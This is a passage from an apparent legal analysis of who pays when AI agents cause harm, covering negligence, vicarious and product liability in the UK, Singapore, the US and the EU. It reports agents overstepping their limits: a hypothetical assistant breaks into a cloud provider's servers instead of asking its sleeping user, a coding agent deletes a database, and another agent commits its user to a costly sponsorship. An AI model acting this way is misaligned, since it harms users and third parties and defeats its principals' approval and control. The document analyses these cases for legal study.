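AB 316 also doesn't specify which firm pays when several are involved. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan describes an agent that splits up a job and passes the parts to other companies' agents, in a combination that no person chose. The deployer may not know which agents worked for it, so it is hard to tell which ones it authorised. Srinivasan proposes recording every handover between agents. Legislators could also presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible, which would give that developer a reason to choose its partners carefully.

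### What the deployer and the developer would do

Like a keeper rule, vicarious liability would discourage deployers from using agents where the likely harm outweighs the benefit. It would also give them a strong reason to remove unused permissions and require approval for deletions and payments. Deployers could not reduce their liability by replacing staff with software. A deployer that supervises an agent badly may also be liable for its own negligence.

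If courts adopted an objective standard for the agent's conduct, the deployer would pay only for mistakes that a careful person would not have made. In the example, the deployer's $500 precaution avoids $2,000 of expected loss, so it is worthwhile for the deployer if at least a quarter of that loss comes from such mistakes. The victim would go unpaid if the agent failed in a strange way that no human standard covers or, as before, if the deployer had no money.

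The larger weakness is that a deployer cannot correct or deter an agent as an employer can correct or deter an employee. Employers can retrain, discipline and dismiss employees, who also have their own reasons to be careful because they can lose their jobs or be sued. An AI agent has no wages or savings at stake, and a deployer usually cannot retrain the model. A federal appeals court had earlier refused to hold individual supervisors liable for discrimination, partly because it reasoned that an employer that has to pay will quickly correct them. Judge Lin declined to apply that reasoning to Workday because its customers were not alleged to have such tight control over its tools.

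The model developer would bear the cost only indirectly, if deployers switched to safer models or recovered their losses from it. An employer that has paid a victim can in principle recover the money from the careless employee, but a deployer cannot recover anything from software. It would need an indemnity in its contract or a separate claim against the builder or developer. Most small deployers have little power to negotiate such an indemnity. Without one, they would have to prove what went wrong inside the model, a difficult task that vicarious liability spares the victim.

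## Negligence at each layer of the chain

Negligence lets a victim sue whichever firm was careless, including a model developer that vicarious liability would probably not cover, but the victim has to prove what that firm did wrong. Singapore's working group applied negligence to a hypothetical case, which takes up much of IMDA's May 2026 discussion paper.

### Alice's assistant

Company Y sells a personal assistant that operates a computer as a person would. Its terms forbid illegal use, warn that the agent may act unexpectedly and make users responsible for whatever it does. Alice gives the agent a link to a document, stored with a cloud provider, Z, that contains her phone number and card details. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

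One day Alice tells the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document, and it breaks into Z's servers to get it. The break-in prolongs the outage and costs Z money. It also makes other people's documents public, and some of those people lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the agent describes the break-in as a high-impact action that it would normally raise with Alice, but adds that she is asleep and the class may soon be full.

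The facts resemble the Australian fitness-class incident. Z and the people whose data leaked now want compensation from someone.

In July 2026, Lavy, Munden and colleagues set out how English law deals with unintended harm caused by AI in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. They wrote the statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos. It does not bind courts, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts have widely cited the UKJT's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Negligence matters more in England because the UKJT rules out vicarious liability for an AI's own acts.

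### Did anyone owe Z a duty of care?

A Singapore court would first ask whether the defendant could foresee that its carelessness might harm someone like Z. IMDA's group generally agreed that every firm in the chain could foresee this. The court would then ask how close and direct the relationship between the parties was (proximity), and whether there were policy reasons to refuse a duty of care.

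Proximity is harder for Z to establish. Y may have been best placed to prevent the break-in, but it had no dealings with Z, and its agent could reach almost any system on the internet. If Y owed Z a duty, it might owe one to the whole world, which courts are unwilling to accept.

Some members replied that control creates proximity, because a firm that decides how an agent works ought to have its potential victims in mind. Firms also intend their agents to run at a large scale, and customers expect firms to keep fixing security flaws. IMDA accepts that such a duty would need limits. One limit could favour Z over other strangers, because Alice had connected the agent to Z's service. The people whose data leaked are less directly connected to the agent. Y's disclaimer may narrow its duty to Alice, but Z never agreed to it.

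The UKJT would look at how specialised the product is. *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, summarises the UKJT's example of software that helps radiologists read scans. The developer may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The developer of a general-purpose model probably owes no duty for uses it could not foresee. A&O Shearman adds that English courts are very reluctant to recognise a duty to an indeterminate class of people. Y's assistant falls between these cases. It can do almost anything on a computer, but Y sold it for daily errands and knew that users would leave it to work alone.

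The UKJT thinks a firm is more likely to have taken on a duty if it has already sent out updates to reduce risks. This seems to punish firms for fixing problems, but A&O Shearman expects the effect to be small because withholding a fix makes harm more likely and may also lead to a firm being found careless.

### What reasonable care might have required

IMDA's group began with what each party controlled and asked what it could reasonably have done with that control.

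| Party | What it controlled | What reasonable care might have required |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests and limits on the model's output | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal or harmful acts; disclose known gaps, such as how often it asks for confirmation |
| Tool provider | The software that carried out the agent's actions in the browser | Perhaps block websites already known to be harmful |
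| Agent builder (Y) | Standing instructions, choice of tools, approval steps | Test whether the agent obeys instructions and stays within the law; add safeguards if it does not; let users oversee it; disclose remaining risks |
| User (Alice) | The task, her instructions and her own supervision | Tell the agent to ask first, as she did; perhaps watch it work |
| Cloud provider (Z) | The security of its servers | Meet industry standards, as the hypothetical assumes it did; perhaps keep agents out |

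The tool provider has a good defence, because its software worked as intended and carried out the action the agent selected. Alice's position is also strong. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", since Y marketed the agent to the general public. She could have stayed up to watch the agent, but constant supervision would be a heavy burden and defeat much of the purpose of an assistant.

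A newer question is whether businesses like Z must protect themselves against other people's agents, for example with tests that only humans can pass. The group thought this might depend on whether the business knew about or wanted visits from agents, and that expectations could rise as agents become common. If Z's security had been poor, Z would receive less compensation and might owe money to the people whose documents it stored.

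Much of the argument would therefore concern Y and the model developer. Alice's instruction to ask first was only text in a prompt, which a model can disregard. Y could have used ordinary code to require her approval. This is fairly easy for payments but harder for break-ins, because the software must first recognise that a series of actions amounts to a break-in. A court would need evidence both that the agent ignored Alice and that a workable safeguard existed.

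Nobody in the group could say what level of safeguards is reasonable, and members disagreed about how much to ask of model developers. They discussed graduated oversight, in which software monitors routine tasks and a person authorises significant ones. Warnings can also count as care, but a general-purpose agent can fail in so many ways that its builder may be able to say little more than "it may act unexpectedly". If such a warning were enough, every firm could issue one and leave the risk with Alice.

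A question raised in Solicitors Journal is what reasonable care means for a system whose deployer cannot reliably predict its behaviour. According to Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, the UKJT's answer is that courts can use industry guidance and expert evidence, and can consider how a firm chose and tested its model and whether it should have used AI at all. If machine learning shaped the system's behaviour, courts would examine the data that went into it and how its outputs were tested. Courts already judge doctors and engineers this way, but those professions have had decades to settle their practices, while agent-building practices can change between the accident and the trial.

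### Proving what caused the break-in

Z must also show that the precaution it says was missing would probably have prevented its loss. The agent's written reasoning helps Alice because it suggests that the agent registered her instruction and disregarded it, so a better-worded prompt would have made no difference. But that reasoning, like the PocketOS agent's "confession", may not match the process that produced the action.

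Some members thought it might be impossible to find out what went wrong. An expert can inspect ordinary code if the claimant can obtain it and pay for the work. With a trained model, the expert would have to assess whether the training data was large, varied and accurately labelled enough, and there is no agreed number of examples for training a model properly. Other members thought courts could manage these difficulties as they have managed others.

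The UKJT takes the second view and suggests several ways of filling the gap. If a defendant's own carelessness left the evidence incomplete, a court can treat the claimant's evidence generously. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), for example, an employer could not benefit from its failure to measure the noise on its ships. A court might take the same approach to a builder that should have logged its agent's actions but did not.

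Experiments are probably more useful, because an expert can give an agent the same task a thousand times, with and without a particular safeguard. If the agent broke into a test system in 40 runs without an approval step and in none with one, Z would have good evidence against Y. The expert would need the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn, and a reasonable copy of the conditions that night.

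English courts also have special rules for cases where ordinary proof fails. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had breathed asbestos dust while working for several employers, and scientists could not tell whose dust had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. Courts have not extended this rule beyond personal injury, so it would not help Z as things stand.

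A separate rule covers several careless parties who together cause one harm. It might apply if it would have taken both better training and an approval step to stop the agent. Each firm could then be liable for materially contributing to the loss.

Y might argue that its carelessness did not legally cause the harm, because the agent itself chose to break in. The UKJT compares an autonomous AI with a child, whose deliberate acts usually do not release a careless adult from liability. The people who lost money to identity thieves must also explain why Y should be liable for a loss that criminals chose to inflict. Still, preventing theft is one of the main reasons for keeping such data private, so a court could well treat the theft as a natural result of the leak.

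### What has to be foreseeable

Much of the dispute about agents comes from confusing three meanings of foreseeability. A duty of care requires that some harm to the claimant was foreseeable. Damages are limited to foreseeable types of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss. The law generally does not require anyone to have foreseen how the harm came about.

The classic authority is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and one fell in, causing an explosion that burned a boy. The boy won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. IMDA gives a similar example of a firm whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The firm may not have foreseen theft, but it could foresee that its agent might cause financial loss, at least by trading badly.

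The difficulty is deciding how broadly to describe the type of harm. Z's loss was foreseeable if the type is "financial loss", but perhaps not if it is "disruption to a cloud service that an intruder has entered". Some members thought the break-in was an abnormal and disproportionate escalation for an assistant that makes restaurant bookings.

Others argued that unpredictability is itself foreseeable, because everyone in the industry knows that agents find unexpected routes to a goal, and firms choose how much freedom to give them. The objection is that foreseeing "something unexpected" is not foreseeing a type of harm, and a test that anything can satisfy no longer limits liability. Moreover, Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that general foreseeability may establish that a firm owed some duty of care but does not help a court divide the fault among several firms.

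Since the PocketOS incident and Anthropic's warning to investors about rogue agents, it has become easier to argue that the known unpredictability of agents makes the harm they cause foreseeable. A developer that has given such a warning will struggle to persuade a court that it could not have foreseen an agent going rogue.

The manner of harm still matters when a court decides whether a firm was careless, because a firm cannot guard against a failure it has no way to predict. The UKJT accepts that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure hard to foresee. So Z could show that its loss was not too remote and still lose because Y had taken every sensible precaution.

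This may explain why accounts of the UKJT's statement seem to conflict. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes it as finding that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". A&O Shearman reports that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous agents without developing the law further. These accounts can both be true, because greater autonomy gives a firm more reason to supervise but also produces more acts that the firm can call unforeseeable.

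### When everyone took care

IMDA's group accepted that the agent might have broken in even though every party took reasonable care. Suppose Y's tests had shown that the agent almost always asks before a high-impact action, and Y had added sensible safeguards for the remaining cases. Z would then recover nothing in negligence. Z's uncompensated loss corresponds to the $1,000 a year that victims still bear in the earlier numerical example.

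The group left open who should bear such losses. It suggested considering what the firms had disclosed, who benefits from the agent, whether anyone's reliance on it was reasonable, and who had insurance. Most of these factors favour Z and the people whose data leaked, who had received no warning from Y, had not chosen to rely on its agent and gained nothing from Alice's booking. But these are arguments for changing the law, since negligence does not compensate people merely because they were innocent.

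English law makes an exception for duties that a party cannot discharge by delegating the work, such as a hospital's duty to its patients. If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool that fails, it will probably have to compensate the patient even if it chose and used the tool carefully. It can then seek a contribution from the tool's developer. A patient is therefore much better protected than Z, who had no comparable relationship with Alice or Y.

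### The case for suing model developers in negligence

American law professor Ryan Calo expects that courts will probably require victims to prove negligence. Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this would mostly be the right choice for model developers, and points out that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them now.

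The first argument for negligence is that it covers the many ways a general-purpose model can do harm, including several that involve no sale of a product. A developer may use a model carelessly inside the company, let thieves steal its weights or publish the weights for anyone to download. Negligence applies to all of these because it depends only on whether the developer took reasonable care.

The second argument for negligence is that it lets a court take into account benefits to people who never pay the developer. A model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker, but it can also help a company fix the flaws before its customers suffer. If the developer had to pay for every attack and could not charge everyone the fixes protected, it might withhold a model that does more good than harm. The argument is weaker for Alice's assistant, whose benefits go mostly to Alice and the firms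 she pays.

Ramakrishnan's defence is qualified because American negligence law leaves a gap that the article calls a "remedial black hole". Suppose a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer. The developer usually owed no duty to prevent the loss because it is purely financial, and the agent cannot be sued for fraud as a human seller could. Z might face the same obstacle in an American court if the break-in damaged no property.

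The proposed remedy would give developers a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them, such as breaking into a company's servers. This would help Z a great deal, though Z would still have to prove that the developer had been careless. It also partly answers the objection about a duty to the whole world, because it covers only serious misconduct and not every financial loss that an agent might cause.

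Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone if the model clearly malfunctions, much as a court might when a self-driving car runs a red light. Victims of shocking behaviour can often find other evidence, but looking for it costs money, which discourages claims and lowers settlements. A stronger version of the rule would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. For a developer that cannot explain its own model, this would come close to strict liability.

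The inference works best when one company built everything. In Alice's case, the break-in suggests something was wrong with the agent, but it doesn't show whether the developer trained the model badly or Y gave it too much freedom. A court might have to apply the inference to both and let each produce its records.

### A "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao proposes a more specific test of care, the "Reasonable Agent" standard, which draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view of plans as commitments that guide and limit later choices. Roughly, a well-designed agent would do four things: check its steps against the user's limits (constraint verification), disclose how far its information can be trusted (epistemic transparency), confirm important changes of plan (runtime grounding), and keep a record that investigators can use (forensic logging).

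A real incident shows why confirmation matters. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman could not afford it and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao would ask whether the sponsorship was part of a plan Heyneman shared or whether the agent chose it without presenting it to him. The log of his exchanges with the agent would be the main evidence.

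Alice's case is easier under this test, because the log would contain her instruction to ask first and no request for approval. The standard would also give builders something definite to design for. A court would judge features that an expert can check, such as whether the product had a confirmation step and whether it worked. But these features belong mostly to the finished agent, so the standard would be less useful for judging whether the developer trained the model carefully. It is not yet law, though a court could adopt parts of it, most easily if builders had already made them common practice.

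### What negligence rewards and what it misses

Negligence law gives firms the most reason to take precautions that outsiders can see and whose cost a court can compare with the harm they prevent. Approval steps, narrow permissions, logs and documented tests are examples. A model developer that keeps control of its model can also monitor it after release, fix new faults and suspend dangerous users, and a court may expect it to do so.

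A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up that control, so its main precaution is deciding whether to publish. Open release also lets independent researchers study a model's safety in ways an API does not allow. A jury would have to weigh that benefit against the danger, which is much harder than deciding whether Y should have added an approval step.

Negligence law does little to limit how widely careful firms use agents. It may even encourage use, because the UKJT thinks professionals could be negligent for failing to use AI. For example, a solicitor could be negligent for not advising a client to consider an AI tool to review a large volume of documents.

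A more serious gap concerns risks that nobody has found yet. Suppose the developer in the earlier example does not know about the failure that its $1,500 precaution would prevent, and finding it would take $1,000 of research. The research and precaution together cost $2,500 and avoid $4,000 of expected loss, so they are worthwhile. But if a court would excuse the developer because the failure was hard to predict, the developer saves $2,500 by not looking.

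In a negligence case, a court can judge a developer by what it ought to have known. If the court treats the missing research as careless and makes the developer pay for the loss, developers again have a reason to investigate. But the court must then work out what the research would have found, and the people best able to say usually work for the developer. A company that does investigate may also create documents that a claimant later uses to prove it knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that liability alone can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and calls for government bodies or neutral experts with the power to ensure that developers do both.

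## Product liability in the United States

In American product liability, Z would have to show a defect in the agent rather than wrongdoing by Company Y or the model developer, as in negligence. This may be easier for an outsider, depending on the kind of defect. State courts make most of this law, and many follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1998 summary that recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings.

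### What makes an agent defective

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, as a bottle with cracked glass does. Liability for these defects is strict, but they are rare in software because every customer gets the same copy. If Alice's assistant broke into Z's servers, other copies would have been prone to do so too. A release that Y shipped with the approval step switched off by mistake would be a clearer example of a manufacturing defect. Z might argue that the agent departed from its design by disobeying Alice, because Y intended it to obey her, but that reasoning would make every failure a manufacturing defect, since no maker intends its product to hurt anyone.

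Most claims would therefore concern design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would reasonably expect. This test suits Z quite well, since people who buy an assistant for errands do not expect it to break into a company's servers, especially after telling it to ask first. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, rely on the same test in their case against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

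Y could reply that the public has no settled expectation of how safe agents are, and that its own warnings had lowered expectations. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to products whose safe performance jurors can judge from everyday experience. A court might decide that a dispute about how to train a language model requires expert testimony.

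The other test weighs risk against utility. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Z would have to propose such a design, perhaps an agent that cannot log in to another company's servers until the user approves.

In the earlier example of a possible $1,000,000 loss, the agent builder's precaution costs $900 a year and avoids $3,000 of expected loss, so an agent without it would probably be defective. But the test also counts lost usefulness. If the precaution were an approval step whose delays cost the deployer another $2,500 a year, it would cost $3,400 in total to avoid $3,000 of expected loss, and the builder could leave it out without being liable.

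A product can also be defective because its maker gave inadequate instructions or warnings. For example, if Y had disclosed how often the agent skipped confirmation in tests, Alice could have kept it away from her sensitive documents. Under the Restatement, though, a warning generally does not replace a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. This matters to outsiders like Z, who never see the warning.

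### Why design claims resemble negligence

The risk-utility test resembles the Hand formula, but it judges a product's design instead of a person's conduct. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch 2025), a law-and-economics article, concludes that design-defect claims do not generally impose strict liability. Someone harmed by a complicated agent may have to show that the developer could reasonably have anticipated and tested for the situation that led to the harm, which is much the same as proving negligence.

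The claimant still need not show which decision inside the firm was careless, and can usually sue a distributor that had no part in the design. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That would help Z a great deal, because the developer holds most of the evidence about other ways to train its model. In most states, Z would have to find that evidence and pay an expert to explain it.

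Z would find it easier to propose a better design for the software around the model than for the model itself. Z could test an added approval step at fairly low cost, but no one will retrain a large model for one lawsuit. A rival's model that pauses for approval before acting in the same test might serve as the alternative design, although the developer would point to whatever that model does worse.

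### Is software a product?

None of these tests applies if the agent is a service. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property sold commercially, and includes other things, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used in a similar way. An agent that runs on its maker's computers for a monthly fee resembles a service, and its maker could argue that it never sold anything. Herbosch still expects courts to treat agents as products, because courts have usually read the definition broadly.

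The best-known ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, killed himself in February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed.

Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. For example, they had refused to apply product liability to video games that allegedly inspired killings. But Garcia also complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Judge Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She drew on a Florida case about a Lyft driver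 who hit someone, allegedly because Lyft's app was distracting. The companies also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

The court assumed Garcia's allegations were true when it ruled, and no jury tested them. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle her case and several others, Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

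Later cases have not settled the question. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, but the court would not extend product liability to those features (SCOCAblog, *The platform is the product*). In February a California court had coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, which claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In October OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing in part that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

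In one of the California suits, the victim was not the user, so her position is closer to Z's. Suzanne Adams's son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Adams's estate is suing in state court, and a separate federal case on behalf of her son's estate continues, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

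*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the possibility that early wins like *Garcia* will give claimants false hope. Judge Conway's ruling in that case decided whether the chatbot is a product for some of the claims, so *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, goes a little too far in describing that question as still open. But the article is right that courts have not adopted a general theory of when a chatbot is defective.

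All these cases concern personal injuries attributed to chatbots or social media. An agent's maker would find it harder to argue that its software is only words. The command that deleted PocketOS's database was text, but it worked more like a switch and expressed no idea to anyone.

Legislators could settle the matter by statute. A New Jersey bill would class chatbots as products and make providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. Because this liability would cover only users, it would not help strangers like Z. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in November 2026.

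### Lost money and lost data

The economic loss rule is probably a bigger obstacle for people harmed by AI agents than the definition of a product. Under this rule, product liability covers only injury to people, damage to property other than the defective product, and financial losses that follow from such injury or damage. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court rejected a product liability claim over ship turbines that had damaged only themselves, reasoning that buyers can bargain for a warranty against that kind of loss. Herbosch points out that product liability bars claims for purely economic loss more consistently than negligence does.

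PocketOS's database was not part of Cursor, so deleting it damaged something other than the product. In insurance disputes, American courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property that software can damage. A federal court in Arizona held in 2000 that the loss of a computer's programming was physical damage, but a federal appeals court decided in 2003 that data was not tangible property.

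The car rental firms would have an even weaker claim, because their losses followed from damage to a database that belonged to PocketOS. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court denied compensation to businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of the area. Those businesses sued for negligence, but the court's concern that such liability would have no clear limit applies equally to claims over a defective agent. The rental firms might reply that the booking records were their own property, wherever PocketOS stored them.

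The rule also weakens the incentive to take precautions. Suppose that only a fifth of the expected loss in the example is injury or property damage. The model developer's $1,500 precaution then saves it at most $800 in liability, and the builder's $900 precaution saves it at most $600. Neither firm would take its precaution, although each would still be well worth taking for society. A contract could restore some of the incentive by making the suppliers pay for the deployer's financial losses, but it would cover third parties' losses only if the deployer had to compensate them.

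### Is a model a component?

Y is liable for a defective model inside its agent, as Buick was for its wheel. Under Section 5 of the Restatement, the supplier of a part is also liable to Z if the part was itself defective and that defect caused the harm. The supplier of a sound part can be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. Otherwise, a supplier of sound parts, such as bolts, does not have to study every machine its customers build.

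A model sold for others to build on looks like a component, but it is not obvious which faults belong to the model. A model that tends to look for other credentials after one fails would be dangerous in almost any agent, so a court could call it defective in itself. The lack of a hard stop on deletions is a fault in Cursor alone. Many faults fall between these two because they matter in some uses and not others. For example, a model that asks for confirmation 97% of the time may be good enough for drafting emails but not for managing databases.

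Google was the alleged component supplier in *Garcia*. Garcia claimed that Character.AI's model originated at Google, and that Google supplied intellectual property and the computing power the product depended on. Judge Conway held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable. Computing power alone would be a weak basis for liability, since cloud companies rent chips to many businesses whose products they do not shape, but Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character.AI. By contrast, the ruling cited an earlier case in which designing car seats together with the carmaker was not enough to make the seat supplier a substantial participant.

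The participation rule could discourage developers from giving useful help. A developer whose engineers help Y set permissions and test its agent may share liability for the result, while one that only supplies an API and a manual probably will not.

A supplier can often meet its duty to warn by informing an expert buyer. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), California's Supreme Court allowed suppliers to rely on a knowledgeable buyer to pass warnings on, provided that the reliance is actual and reasonable. A developer that had told Y how often its model failed to ask for confirmation would therefore have a good defence to a claim that it should have told Alice. It would not have this defence if it knew about a hidden fault and Y did not.

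The maker of the finished product may have to warn more than one party. Herbosch cites *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), in which Washington's Supreme Court held that the maker of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital that bought it, not only the surgeon who used it. By analogy, an agent builder should warn the deployer's management as well as the employee who gives the agent its tasks.

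### Fine-tuning and open weights

A manufacturer is generally liable for its product as it was when it left the factory. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable because the employer had substantially modified the machine, even if the manufacturer knew that customers made such changes. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder without its guard, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn against removing a safety feature. Some other states hold manufacturers liable for harm from modifications they could have foreseen.

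Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. If a builder fine-tunes a model to stop asking for confirmation, it has deliberately removed a safeguard, so the developer would have a strong defence. More often, a builder wants the model to learn a company's vocabulary or procedures and weakens a safeguard by accident. An expert could then give the original and the altered model the same task. If both search for a token, the fault was probably there before the fine-tuning. Without such a comparison, as Herbosch notes, later training can make it difficult or impossible to prove that the defect existed when the developer sold the model.

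Open weights further strengthen the developer's defence, because anyone can alter the model and the developer takes no part in building the agents that use it. A developer that gives the weights away may also argue that it is not in the business of selling them, though this would be less convincing from a company that uses free models to attract paying customers.

*Garcia* leaves open whether a developer's openly released model weights are a component. Judge Conway said that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. She compared that situation to one in which generic manufacturers had copied drug companies' labels. But running a developer's own weights is different from copying a published idea, because the weights are much more like a part that the developer made.

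### Are agents ordinary products?

Herbosch disagrees with the many scholars who think agents are too unpredictable and opaque for existing law. Cars also malfunction in ways that nobody can fully list, and courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical cases. Developers are generally best placed to make agents safer, and can spread the cost through their prices. Deployers should bear more responsibility the better they understand an agent's limits. For example, a doctor who knows a diagnostic tool's error rate should not be able to blame its developer for every mistake.

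Existing law does not quite produce this result, because it treats most bad output as a design defect, which is judged by a test of reasonableness. In a shorter essay, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), Herbosch therefore suggests treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect. If the product is the finished model, its training data is like the steel in a car, and the developer would be strictly liable for poor data even if it had chosen the data carefully.

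Herbosch would borrow the "loss of chance" rule from medical cases when causation is uncertain. Suppose better training would have cut the chance of a break-in from 5% to 3%. If a break-in happens, the probability that the poor training caused it is 40%. A claimant who must prove that the training more likely than not caused the break-in recovers nothing, but under the loss-of-chance rule would receive $40,000 of a $100,000 loss.

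The best objection is that an ordinary product has a known use, whereas a general-purpose agent chooses how to reach its goal. The persistence that helps an agent find a clever repair can also lead it to use someone else's password, so it is hard to say which part of the design was wrong or what a deployer should have known. Herbosch limits the article to "weak" AI that performs specific, targeted tasks, which poorly describes the agents that companies sell in 2026. The essay accepts that the law may later have to take more account of the agent's own behaviour. The article also treats the developer and the other upstream firms as one, so it offers little guidance on how Anthropic and Anysphere should divide a loss.

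The objection is much stronger for the model than for the software around it. A coding agent without a hard stop on deletions is defective in much the same way as a press without a guard. But there is no agreed standard for "poor" training data, so a court might have to decide what data a reasonable developer would have used. That would bring back the test that Herbosch wants to avoid.

### The AI LEAD Act

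In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* quotes Hawley comparing AI to a defective toy car that injures a child.

According to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Leake Andersson, developers would be liable for unreasonable designs, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. Taking all possible care would not be a defence to liability for unreasonably dangerous defects, but a substantial modification by someone else could be. A court could also infer a design defect from the kind of incident that ordinarily results from one, much as Ramakrishnan would let juries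 infer carelessness.

A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. PocketOS probably did neither by leaving a token in a file, so only state law would cover its carelessness. An agent builder would probably count as the developer of its own agent, but the summary has only two categories, developer and deployer, so it is unclear how the builder and the model developer would share a loss.

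If the developer were insolvent or outside the court's reach, a deployer might have to pay in its place, with a right to recover the developer's share later. Businesses would then have a reason to prefer suppliers that victims can sue and that can pay. But Leake Andersson reports that "deployer" includes someone who uses an AI product for personal purposes. Read literally, that definition could make Alice pay for defects in Y's agent if Y went bankrupt, even though she had taken every sensible precaution.

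The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A December 2025 executive order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI but did not address product liability. In the autumn of 2026 a bipartisan group of senators called for broader liability, both civil and criminal, for makers and users of advanced AI, citing attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

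### What each firm has reason to do

Under current law, product liability puts the most pressure on the agent builder, because the builder is responsible for the whole agent and a claimant can point to a missing safeguard that competitors already offer. Where an agent could injure someone or damage property, the builder has good reason to add approval steps and to choose a model that behaves well in the builder's own tests.

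The model developer has reason to fix faults that would be dangerous in any agent and to tell builders about other faults. But it also has reason to avoid involvement in the finished product. Its liability is likely to shrink when others fine-tune its model.

A deployer that only uses an agent does not sell it, so it usually faces no product liability claim and is liable to third parties mainly for negligence. It still has a reason to be careful, because it may have to bear part of its own losses. If PocketOS won damages from Anysphere, for example, a court in most states would reduce them by PocketOS's share of the fault.

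## European Union law: the new product directive and the withdrawn AI directive

American courts are still arguing over whether an AI agent is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. A new directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of carelessness, and it covers products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. A directive tells each member state what its law must achieve, so victims sue under national statutes. In 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, withdrew a second proposed directive that would have helped people who must prove that someone was at fault for harm done by AI.

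### From operators to products

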